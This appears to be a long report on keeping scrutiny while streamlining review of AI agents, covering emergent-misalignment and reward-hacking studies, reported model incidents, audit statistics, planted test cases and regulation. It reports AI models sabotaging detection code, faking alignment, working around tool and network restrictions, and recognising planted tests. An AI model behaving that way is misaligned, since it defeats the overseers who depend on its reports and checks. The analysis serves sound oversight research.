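The best evidence that small errors can be a warning comes from experiments in which researchers train a model on a narrow fault and then look for misbehavior elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that weren't disclosed to the user. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% on a larger set, while the original model almost never did.

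The effect depended on context. In another version of the training data, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same flawed code, but the broader misbehavior didn't appear.

Anthropic researchers studied a more realistic fault in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). Reward hacking means taking shortcuts to a good grade in training. The researchers taught a model about tricks such as making a program exit early so that its tests appear to pass. They then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks where those tricks worked, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results.

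As the model learned to cheat, it also got worse on tests of other misbehavior that nobody had trained it to show. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, its written reasoning showed it pretending to be aligned in about half of its responses. Ordinary safety training, which used chat-like prompts, made it behave well in chats but left much of the misbehavior in agent tasks, so someone who reviewed only its chats would have thought the problem was solved.

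The researchers also found that adding a line that permitted cheating to the training instructions reduced the broader misbehavior by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. Two models could therefore cheat equally often but differ greatly in how dangerous they are, so the number of small errors is a poor measure of the larger risk.

These experiments give a good reason to review training environments carefully. The work is repetitive, and Anthropic's reviewers have wrongly dismissed some alerts about faulty environments. A faulty environment can teach a model to cheat. If the cheating spreads to other behavior, a mistake in routine review has both hidden a warning of a serious problem and caused one.

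But faults don't always spread. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. It sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar settings, but it didn't become more broadly misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to cure its misaligned models almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers corrected for length, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behavior.

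The measurements are also rough. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a common method in which another AI model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so changing either threshold changes the result. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 sets of training data and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. A team that wants to use small errors as a warning should therefore record the type of each one.

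### From minor incidents to serious ones

Safety engineers have argued about a similar idea for decades. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. People usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

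Critics point out that Heinrich's original records no longer exist, so nobody can check the ratio. They also argue that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, cites American insurance data from 1999 to 2003 in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Workers' compensation claims under $2,000 became 34% less frequent, but claims above $50,000 fell by only 7%. If minor and serious accidents had the same causes, they should have fallen at similar rates.

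In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe. But those rates mostly reflected accidents such as falls, and preventing falls does little to prevent explosions.

Still, minor accidents can warn of serious ones. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, used 13 years of data from more than 25,000 mining establishments and found that an increase in less serious incidents at an establishment predicted a higher chance of a death there. The shape of the triangle depended on how they defined severity, so the fixed ratio is wrong. Some, but not all, small accidents have the same causes as large ones.

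Four incidents that Anthropic described in a September 2026 assessment show both the value and the limits of such warnings. In these incidents, its models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

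Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The company had already reported milder forms of both. Claude Fable 5, for example, had found excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical. These earlier errors indicated what might go wrong, but Anthropic says its testing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

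A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the break-ins.

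Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one of the cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October.

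Anthropic nevertheless responded drastically to these minor cases. It cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), and Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) says the cutoff will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. The harm from a tip in a spam folder can't justify that, but the response makes more sense if the cases were evidence about the models. Anthropic says most of them involved "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task. A model with that habit could do real damage elsewhere. The company may also have been under pressure, since some cases involved government websites and it had already had to explain the break-ins.

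Behavior in one setting may also be a poor guide to behavior in another. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar result. Researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AI, after its general training on text and before its training in reasoning. The model behaved worse in situations that resembled the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared after the reasoning training and didn't carry over to more realistic tests.

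If good training doesn't spread far, bad habits may not either, and many small errors won't point to larger problems. But Lindsey's remark is about deliberate attempts to improve a model, and Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment shows that a fault can spread further than the safety training meant to correct it. It makes sense to investigate small errors whose cause could also operate where the stakes are higher. For example, an agent that misnames a temporary file probably doesn't need much attention, but one that gets around a limit on its web tool does, even if it was only trying to read a public page.

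### Practice and skill

Routine review might also matter because it gives people practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that automating the easy parts of a job leaves people with the hard parts, while taking away the work that kept their skills up. An engineer who hasn't read an agent's code for a year may struggle when an alert requires it.

The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI to point out suspicious growths. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the clinics adopted the AI, the doctors used it in only some examinations. The study compares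 examinations done without AI in the three months before adoption with those done without it in the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, but only 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests even very experienced people can become less effective within months. One possible reason is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI to direct their attention.

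The study doesn't prove this, because patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods and other things changed too. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. With AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate. That is hard to explain by the loss of the AI's help alone, and it suggests that the workload or the patients had changed. In randomized trials, AI assistance has generally increased the number of adenomas doctors find. A clinic that always has the AI running might therefore still find more adenomas overall, even if its doctors get worse without it.

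Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomized experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, as a reason to worry about oversight. In the experiment, 52 programmers who knew Python completed tasks with a library they had never used, half of them with an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was largest on questions about debugging. The AI users finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

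How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who had it write the code tended to score below 40%, while those who asked it to explain concepts or answer questions about the code it wrote scored 65% or more. These groups were small and people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may just have been more curious. The programmers without AI also ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think helped them learn. If so, software that keeps people from encountering mistakes can also keep them from learning to recognize them.

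This experiment tested how people learn a new skill in a single session, so it doesn't show how they lose an old one over several years. It may be most relevant to junior engineers, who used to learn a company's code by writing and reviewing small changes. Senior engineers who already know the code have less to lose at first, but their eventual replacements will need to learn it.

Neither study tested people whose routine work was review. Whether that work is worth keeping as practice also depends on what people do while reviewing. Reading a colleague's change and working out why it fails is better practice than clicking "approve" on a hundred shell commands. The fading attention of Anthropic's testers suggests that repeated approvals may even train people to stop looking. A company would therefore probably lose very little skill by removing permission prompts, but it may lose a lot if it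 stops having people read code.

There are already signs of this at AI companies. One Anthropic employee, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That is only one person's account, but someone who can't explain their own project is poorly placed to judge whether an agent has sabotaged it.

### What a good record can justify

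People give agents more freedom after a period of good work, much as they do with new colleagues. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which may be a better use of their attention.

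How much a good record proves depends partly on its length. Suppose an agent has taken n actions, someone has checked them all, and none was seriously harmful. If each action has the same independent chance p of being seriously harmful, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives, for a long record,

p ≈ 3 / n

After a run of actions with no serious errors, the highest rate of serious errors that is still plausible is roughly three divided by the number of actions. After 1,000 clean actions it is 0.3%, which would mean up to 3,000 seriously harmful actions in the next million. To be confident that there will be no more than about three in the next million, a company would need a million clean actions. Agents act quickly enough to make that feasible, but someone has to find out whether each action was harmful. If errors mostly go unrecorded, an agent may have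 a clean record only because nobody checked its actions.

It also assumes that future actions will be like past ones, but the record of past actions can be badly misleading. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its evaluations, training and internal research. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, a rate of less than one in 100 million. But in a simulated exercise that recreated parts of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The transcripts contained so little serious misbehavior largely because they seldom involved that situation.

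Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. A new exercise filled that gap, which more transcripts of ordinary work would not have done, and it let the company compare models. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, which is better but still too often for them to work unsupervised. Even this comparison is uncertain, because in Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident both models caused harm only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated.

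A good record on routine work is decent evidence for letting an agent do more of the same work with fewer checks, but weak evidence for giving it a new kind of access. For that decision, a few hundred realistic tests of the dangerous situation probably provide better evidence than millions of file edits. Streamlining can therefore do only limited damage to serious review. A company that stops recording its agents' minor errors will know less about how they do minor work, but those records could never have shown that the agents were safe with a live database.

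### One radiologist instead of two

The best counterexample to the whole argument is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, an AI system in the trial gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Most scores were low enough for a single reader. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. The trial is a clear case of streamlining because it removed one of two human checks from the cases that looked least dangerous.

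*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual two readers without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, according to earlier results summarized in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Giving every mammogram one reader instead of two would have cut the reading by about 50%, so very few mammograms in the AI group still needed a second reader.

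| | Two readers, no AI | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Catch rate | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. They matter because a system that finds more cancers may look impressive without helping anyone, if the extra ones are small cancers that would never have caused harm. Screening should ideally have caught interval cancers, by contrast.

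ecancer reports that AI-supported screening reduced cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%, but this is too confident. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that the new method was not more than 20% worse, and they succeeded. The improvement in the catch rate is less likely to be a fluke, though it appeared only for invasive cancers and not for those that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

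The trial tested the AI's markings and the loss of the second reader together. The markings may have more than made up for the missing reader, so the trial doesn't show that a second reader adds nothing, or that a hospital could drop one without adding anything in return. But a hospital that adopts the system makes both changes, and on this evidence the combination is better than what it replaces.

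MASAI also kept the feedback needed to detect missed cancers. A woman with a missed cancer will often develop symptoms and see a doctor, whatever the radiologist decided. The researchers could therefore count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. They could then calculate each group's catch rate by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total number found at screening or in the interval. The misdemeanor courts usually get no comparable feedback after a guilty plea. The trial also kept a group with two readers, so the researchers could tell whether a change in the number of misses came from the new method or from something else.

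When two radiologists disagree about a mammogram, each can learn immediately that one of them may have missed something. Most mammograms in the AI group no longer provided that feedback. The remaining feedback came from interval cancers, which can take two years to appear. They are also an imperfect measure of missed cancers, since some were not visible at the time of screening and some slow-growing cancers stay hidden for longer. But unlike a second opinion, they can reveal mistakes that both readers and the AI would make.

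A person still read every mammogram, so the radiologists kept practicing on ordinary cases, though fewer of them. The trial did not measure how well they would read without the AI after years of using it. The Polish colonoscopy results are a reason to check, which a hospital could do by switching the AI off for a random sample of readings.

AI oversight rarely has a sign of missed cases as dependable as an interval cancer, because many harmful approvals never cause a visible problem. A company that wants to streamline review the way MASAI did would have to search for those approvals itself. Without the follow-up, the Swedish researchers would have known that the AI group's radiologists found more cancers with less work, but not that they still missed about one in five.

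## Ways to streamline and keep scrutiny

A company that streamlines its review of AI agents can look for what the review misses by auditing past decisions or planting test cases. It may also have to limit the work that reaches reviewers and check that they still understand what they review.

### Random audits

In a random audit, someone carefully re-examines items chosen by chance, including items the usual reviewer approved. Without audits, most mistaken approvals go unnoticed. The choice has to be random because auditors who pick suspicious items will mostly find the kinds of mistakes they already expect.

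The number of audits a team needs depends on how common errors are. If a share r of the items contain an error, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. A team that wants a chance P of finding at least one error must bring that down to 1 − P. Solving (1 − r)ⁿ = 1 − P gives

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − r)

At an error rate of 5%, a team needs ln(0.01) / ln(0.95), or 90 random audits after rounding up, for a 99% chance of catching at least one error. The size of the queue hardly matters, so 90 audits are enough for ten thousand items or ten million.

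Errors in agent review are probably much rarer than 5%. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, 20 of them bad, and the classifier catches 89% of the bad ones. On average, 2.2 bad actions are approved each day, or roughly 0.022% of all approved actions. A team that audits 100 random approved actions a day would find a bad one about every 45 days, and about 100 bad actions would be approved in that time.

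| Error rate | Audits for a 50% chance of finding an error | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 0.022% | About 3,150 | About 10,500 | About 20,900 |

Auditing 1% of the actions finds only about 1% of the misses, so audits are a poor way to stop individual mistakes. They are better for estimating how often the reviewer fails and for finding recurring causes. If one fault causes half of the misses, the first miss the team finds has an even chance of revealing it, and the team can then search its logs for other misses with the same cause.

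Audits also take a lot of staff time. At ten minutes each, 100 a day would occupy two full-time employees, who would spend about 750 hours for every miss they found. They would typically review thousands of harmless actions between misses, and people search poorly when what they are looking for is that rare. If the auditors overlooked half of the bad actions in their sample, they would find one only every 90 days. Auditors may also defer to the first reviewer if they know that every item was approved, so it helps to mix in some that were blocked.

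A team can find more misses with the same number of audits by auditing risky actions more often. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 actions affect shared systems, and these account for 80% of the misses. If the team spends 80 of its 100 daily audits on them, it will find a miss about once a week. The other 20 audits are still worthwhile because the team may have misjudged which actions are risky.

Even so, random audits can't protect a company from rare disasters. If the classifier wrongly approves one catastrophic action a year, an audit of 1% of actions has a 1% chance of including it, and the audit happens after the damage. A clean record doesn't rule out disasters either. At 100 audits a day, a year without finding a serious error is still compatible with about 300 serious errors among the year's 3.65 million actions. For these dangers, it makes more sense to restrict what agents can reach,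 keep backups and test the dangerous situation directly.

### Planted test cases

A team can plant errors instead of waiting for rare real ones. Airports have done this for decades, using software that inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software reveals that it was a test and records a success; otherwise it reports the miss. The airport learns each screener's catch rate, and screeners get practice with objects they might otherwise never see.

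Planting bad actions measures a catch rate much faster than random auditing does. If the team in the example planted ten a day, it would test 100 in ten days and see about 11 misses. That would give the catch rate to within about 6 percentage points. Finding 11 misses through random audits would take about 500 days.

Planted cases can also help a team estimate how many real bad actions its classifier misses. Suppose the classifier correctly blocks an average of 17.8 real bad actions a day and catches 89% of the planted ones. Dividing 17.8 by 0.89 gives about 20 real bad actions a day, so about 2.2 get through. But this works only if the planted actions are as hard to catch as the real ones. If the classifier actually misses 17% of real bad actions, as Anthropic's did in March, about 3.6 a day get through.

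Planted cases also make bad items less rare for human reviewers, which should help them stay alert, though they will probably raise more false alarms. The main practical difficulty is making sure a planted command never runs. In its experiment on permission prompts, Anthropic did this by changing only the text on the screen.

However, reviewers can learn to spot the tests. An airport screener may recognize the images in the software's library, and engineers may warn each other about a planted command. AI models often recognize tests too. In Anthropic's replica of one of its break-ins, two models correctly said the environment was simulated. An AI reviewer that recognizes a planted command may block it for that reason and then approve a similar command in real work, so the measured catch rate would be too high. Developers can reduce this risk by basing planted cases on real incidents and changing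 as few details as possible. They can also check whether the reviewer's written reasoning mentions a test, although a model may notice one without saying so.

Bodkin and colleagues describe a more demanding version called oversight red-teaming. A company directs an AI system to subvert the company's research, for instance by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether its normal oversight catches the attempt. This tests the whole pipeline instead of one reviewer, and the sabotage can take forms that nobody put in a library. But the company learns only about the kinds of sabotage that the chosen system attempts.

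### Learning from defects found late

Some mistakes become apparent on their own weeks or months after review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies study these mistakes in "oversight effectiveness retrospectives." A company would randomly sample AI-generated work, such as pull requests, data analyses and logs of monitored training runs. For each item, it would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the item had, how serious they were, and whether they were found during review, before production or afterward.

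This addresses the problem of warnings that nobody collects, like the emails from the Houston crime lab. It also lets the company compare changes that only an AI system reviewed with changes that a person also reviewed. If the AI-only changes have more serious late defects, the company has a reason to bring people back. The comparison would need care, because people may be reviewing the more difficult changes.

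The results are easy to misread, though. Suppose a company knows of 50 defects in last quarter's changes, of which reviewers found 40. The apparent catch rate is 80%, but if another 15 defects are undiscovered, the actual rate is about 62%. Newer changes will also seem to have fewer late defects because less time has passed, so the company should compare changes at the same age, such as six months after merging.

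Chan and colleagues acknowledge that later tests and monitoring may catch human errors better than AI errors. People may also disagree about what counts as a defect, especially in a scientific paper, and humans and AI will produce much of the work together. They rate the method's feasibility as low to moderate. They also expect companies to be reluctant to share the results, which could expose weak oversight. A company that judges its teams by these results will encourage them to look less hard for defects.

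Bodkin and colleagues object that these measures lag behind events and include no threshold at which a company must slow down. The lag is unavoidable, but a company could set its own threshold in advance. For example, it could promise to restore human review for any kind of change in which late serious defects double.

### Relaxing checks after a good run

Factories have long had formal rules for deciding when to inspect less. A buyer who receives parts in batches tests a sample from each batch and rejects the batch if the sample contains too many defects. The strictness of the inspection depends on the supplier's recent record. The 1989 version of a widely copied US military standard, MIL-STD-105E, uses roughly these rules:

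| Current inspection | What happens | New inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ten batches pass in a row, with few defects and steady production | Reduced |
| Reduced | One batch fails | Normal |
| Normal | Two of five batches in a row fail | Tightened |
| Tightened | Five batches pass in a row | Normal |
| Tightened | Five batches fail | The buyer stops accepting batches until the supplier fixes the problem |

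The rules deliberately make reduced inspection easier to lose than to earn. A supplier needs ten good batches to qualify but loses it after one bad batch. Buyers save money on reliable suppliers, and the checks return without anyone having to argue for them. This addresses a common weakness of streamlining, where teams drop a check when things go well without agreeing on when to restore it.

In AI oversight, it is hard to find a failure that happens often enough to act as a trigger. Suppose the team in the audit example relaxes its checks after ten days of audits without finding a miss. If the classifier makes 2.2 misses a day, the team has about an 80% chance of finding none in ten days. If the classifier missed twice as many, the chance would still be 64%, so ten days without a finding is little evidence that lighter checks are justified.

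Planted cases are a better trigger. Suppose the team plants 20 a day and tightens its checks whenever the classifier misses six or more. A classifier with the usual 11% miss rate would trigger tighter checks on about 2% of days, while one whose miss rate had risen to 30% would trigger them on 58%.

The military standard also requires steady production, because a supplier's record means little after the supplier replaces its machines. An AI developer should likewise return to normal inspection when it updates the agent or the reviewer. Unlike a metal bolt, a capable AI model might also behave better when it is being watched, so a good run under close inspection is weaker evidence of how it will act when checks are relaxed.

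### Utah's AI prescriptions

A one-year pilot in Utah loosens physician review in three stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The pilot began on October 5, 2026 and lets an AI system from the startup Nolla Health prescribe acne creams and other treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. Physicians then review the AI's decisions afterward, up to the 500th patient, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

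Accounts differ slightly on when the second stage ends. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, also writes that it ends at 500 prescriptions. But in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical advisor, says it covers roughly 500 patients after the first 100.

The pilot limits the harm from a mistake by excluding severe acne and any drug that isn't applied to the skin. Patients also check in every week, and those who don't improve are passed to a clinician. These check-ins give Nolla a way to detect mistakes that doesn't depend on the reviewing physicians. They won't reveal every mistake, because a patient whose skin clears up may never learn that a different treatment would have been safer.

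The early stages include too few patients to rule out rare harm. Under the rule of three, which divides three by the number of cases, 100 patients without a serious error would still be compatible with an error rate of 3%, and 500 with 0.6%. Fadul says the company had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases, which is reassuring if those cases resembled real patients.

The legal terms give Nolla another reason to be careful. Its agreement with the state, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), says that the state is not endorsing the technology. It also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs. An injured patient can therefore sue, which is another way for a mistake to come to light.

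Reaching a fixed number of patients is a weak reason to relax checks unless the AI must also perform well. Another Utah pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients, has such a condition. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, a clinician reviews the first 250 requests before renewal and the next 1,000 afterward, followed by random monthly samples. To leave the first stage, the AI must reach an agreement rate of more than 98%, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. That allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases.

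Results from Utah's first such pilot suggest this standard is demanding. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended in its first five months. When a physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds because a second opinion could only raise it, and both figures rely on the judgment of physicians who worked for Doctronic.

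Slides from the State of Utah report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If so, an AI could fail a 98% agreement standard without being any worse than a physician. If reviewers work for a company that can't expand until its AI meets such a standard, they also have a reason to agree with the AI.

In Doctronic's first stage, physicians reviewed the renewals that the AI refused as well as those it recommended, and judged 31% of the refusals overly cautious. Reviewing both is worth copying because it let the company see both kinds of error before adjusting the system. In the next stage, the company plans to check only 10% of cases, so it will find fewer of the mistakes that any adjustment causes.

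In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, complaining that it had heard about the program only after it was live. The state kept the pilot running but began an independent evaluation, removed one drug from the pilot's list, and set up a joint working group with the board.

### Limiting what comes in

Audits and test cases measure scrutiny, but they don't give reviewers more time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that some institutions should instead limit how much material they accept for review. Careful review is possible only if

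V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' available time. When the left side is larger, reviewers have to skip items or rush them. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who search less and grant more patents after promotions that cut the time they get for each application. The patents they grant are also less likely to be valid.

If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years, because 1.3 to the power of 2.6 is about 2. Even a permanent 95% cut in the workload would delay it by just 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more, and a binding limit on submissions stops V from growing.

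arXiv, the website where many scientists post their papers, limited each person to two submissions a month in 2026. A simple cap like this encourages people to put more into each submission. A software team that limited the number of pull requests would probably get bigger ones, which are harder to review. Naito therefore proposes scoring each item by features that a computer can count, such as the pages, claims and references in a patent application, and capping the total score. People who exceed the cap would have to wait longer.

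Since the system never evaluates the content, it needs no expert time and persuasive text can't affect its decisions. But it can't distinguish an urgent, valuable submission from a worthless one of the same length. Naito acknowledges that it could delay people who need a quick decision and burden some more than others. In a simulation, the design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with only strengthening review. The inputs were assumed rather than measured, so the result shows only that the idea could work.

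The argument is also weaker for automated review. Naito's main result assumes that capacity grows by a fixed amount each year, whereas a company may be able to increase its computing power as fast as its agents increase their output. The argument fits the steps that people perform, such as reading transcripts or reviewing code. An AI company has an advantage over a patent office in managing these steps because it controls the agents that produce the work. It could limit how many agents each engineer runs at once, or block new pull requests when the review queue exceeds a week's work.

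Such a limit reduces output, so companies will resist it if their competitors don't accept one too. Naito also argues that AI output can cause more harm in total even if AI makes fewer mistakes than people, because the volume may grow faster than the error rate falls. That is true, but the extra output may do enough good to justify some extra failures. A limit is easiest to defend where a failure would be severe or irreversible. It becomes a formality if managers raise it whenever the queue fills up.

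### Asking people to explain their work

A company might pass all of these tests and still employ engineers who no longer understand its systems. Open-source reviewers already leave about half as many comments per line of code as they did in early 2024. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to an independent expert.

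An auditor chooses something important, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and studies the code, experiments and records. The team gets short notice of a meeting of up to 90 minutes, which resembles a thesis defense. Team members may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. They must show a deep understanding of the design, code and process, and good familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field struggles with that. Only one of them needs to be able to answer on each important point.

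The team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. A whole unit can lose its permission to release anything if it fails repeatedly. Individuals are not supposed to suffer for a poor result, because people who fear for their jobs will hide what they don't know.

Auditing a random sample of projects can reveal a general decline. If 10% of projects would fail and failures are independent, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of that size would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours of their time, plus 150 hours from the company's staff. At about 45 auditor hours per audit, the 90 audits needed for a 99% chance of detecting a 5% failure rate would take about 4,100 hours, or two full-time auditors for a year.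 A leading AI company could afford this, although there may not be many qualified auditors.

The audits could easily become superficial. A team might cram for the meeting, and an auditor who depends on the company for money or access might avoid failing anyone. The proposal tries to prevent this with short notice and an independent review board. Auditors can also skip the meeting if they decide, after preparing, that a project doesn't need one. That saves time but could let them quietly avoid difficult cases, so the proposal requires a meeting for any project selected at random.

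No company has tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues concede that even a pilot might be hard to interpret, because a run of good results could mean either that staff understand their work or that the questions are too easy. A team can also explain a design perfectly and still have overlooked a flaw in it. The audits are best suited to detecting the slow loss of skill and attention that planted commands can't detect. The prospect of an audit may also help, since people tend to check more carefully when they expect to have to justify a decision.

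### What European law requires

Governments can also require human oversight, and the best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It applies to systems that the law classifies as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, education and policing, so it probably won't cover most coding agents. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The system's provider must enable the people assigned to this job to:

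- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

The measures must be proportionate to the risk. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

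These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them shortly before then. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

Scholars have several reasons to doubt that such rules will work. Naito points out that the rules assume reviewers have time to examine what they approve, however much there is. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on AI providers and does too little about how design and context cause the bias. But the employer who uses a system often decides how many cases a reviewer must handle in a day. The paper also finds that a duty to make people aware of a bias is hard to enforce. Even if regulators could enforce it,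 awareness might not change much, since developers who had heard about problems with agents reported approving less carefully than those who had not.

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, as summarized by Faas and colleagues, an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a risk, control over their own actions (which fatigue can undermine) and the motivation to do the job properly. Article 14 mostly covers power and knowledge. Motivation depends on how employers design the job. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, people who checked an AI system's grading wanted things a law can't easily require: a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its decisions, contact with other reviewers and a sense that their contribution mattered.

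Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require measuring how often overseers catch mistakes, so a company could install a stop button, train its staff about automation bias and still have reviewers who approve nearly everything. But regulators could cite the requirement that systems can be "effectively overseen" to ask for evidence. A company that had planted test cases could then report how many its reviewers caught.
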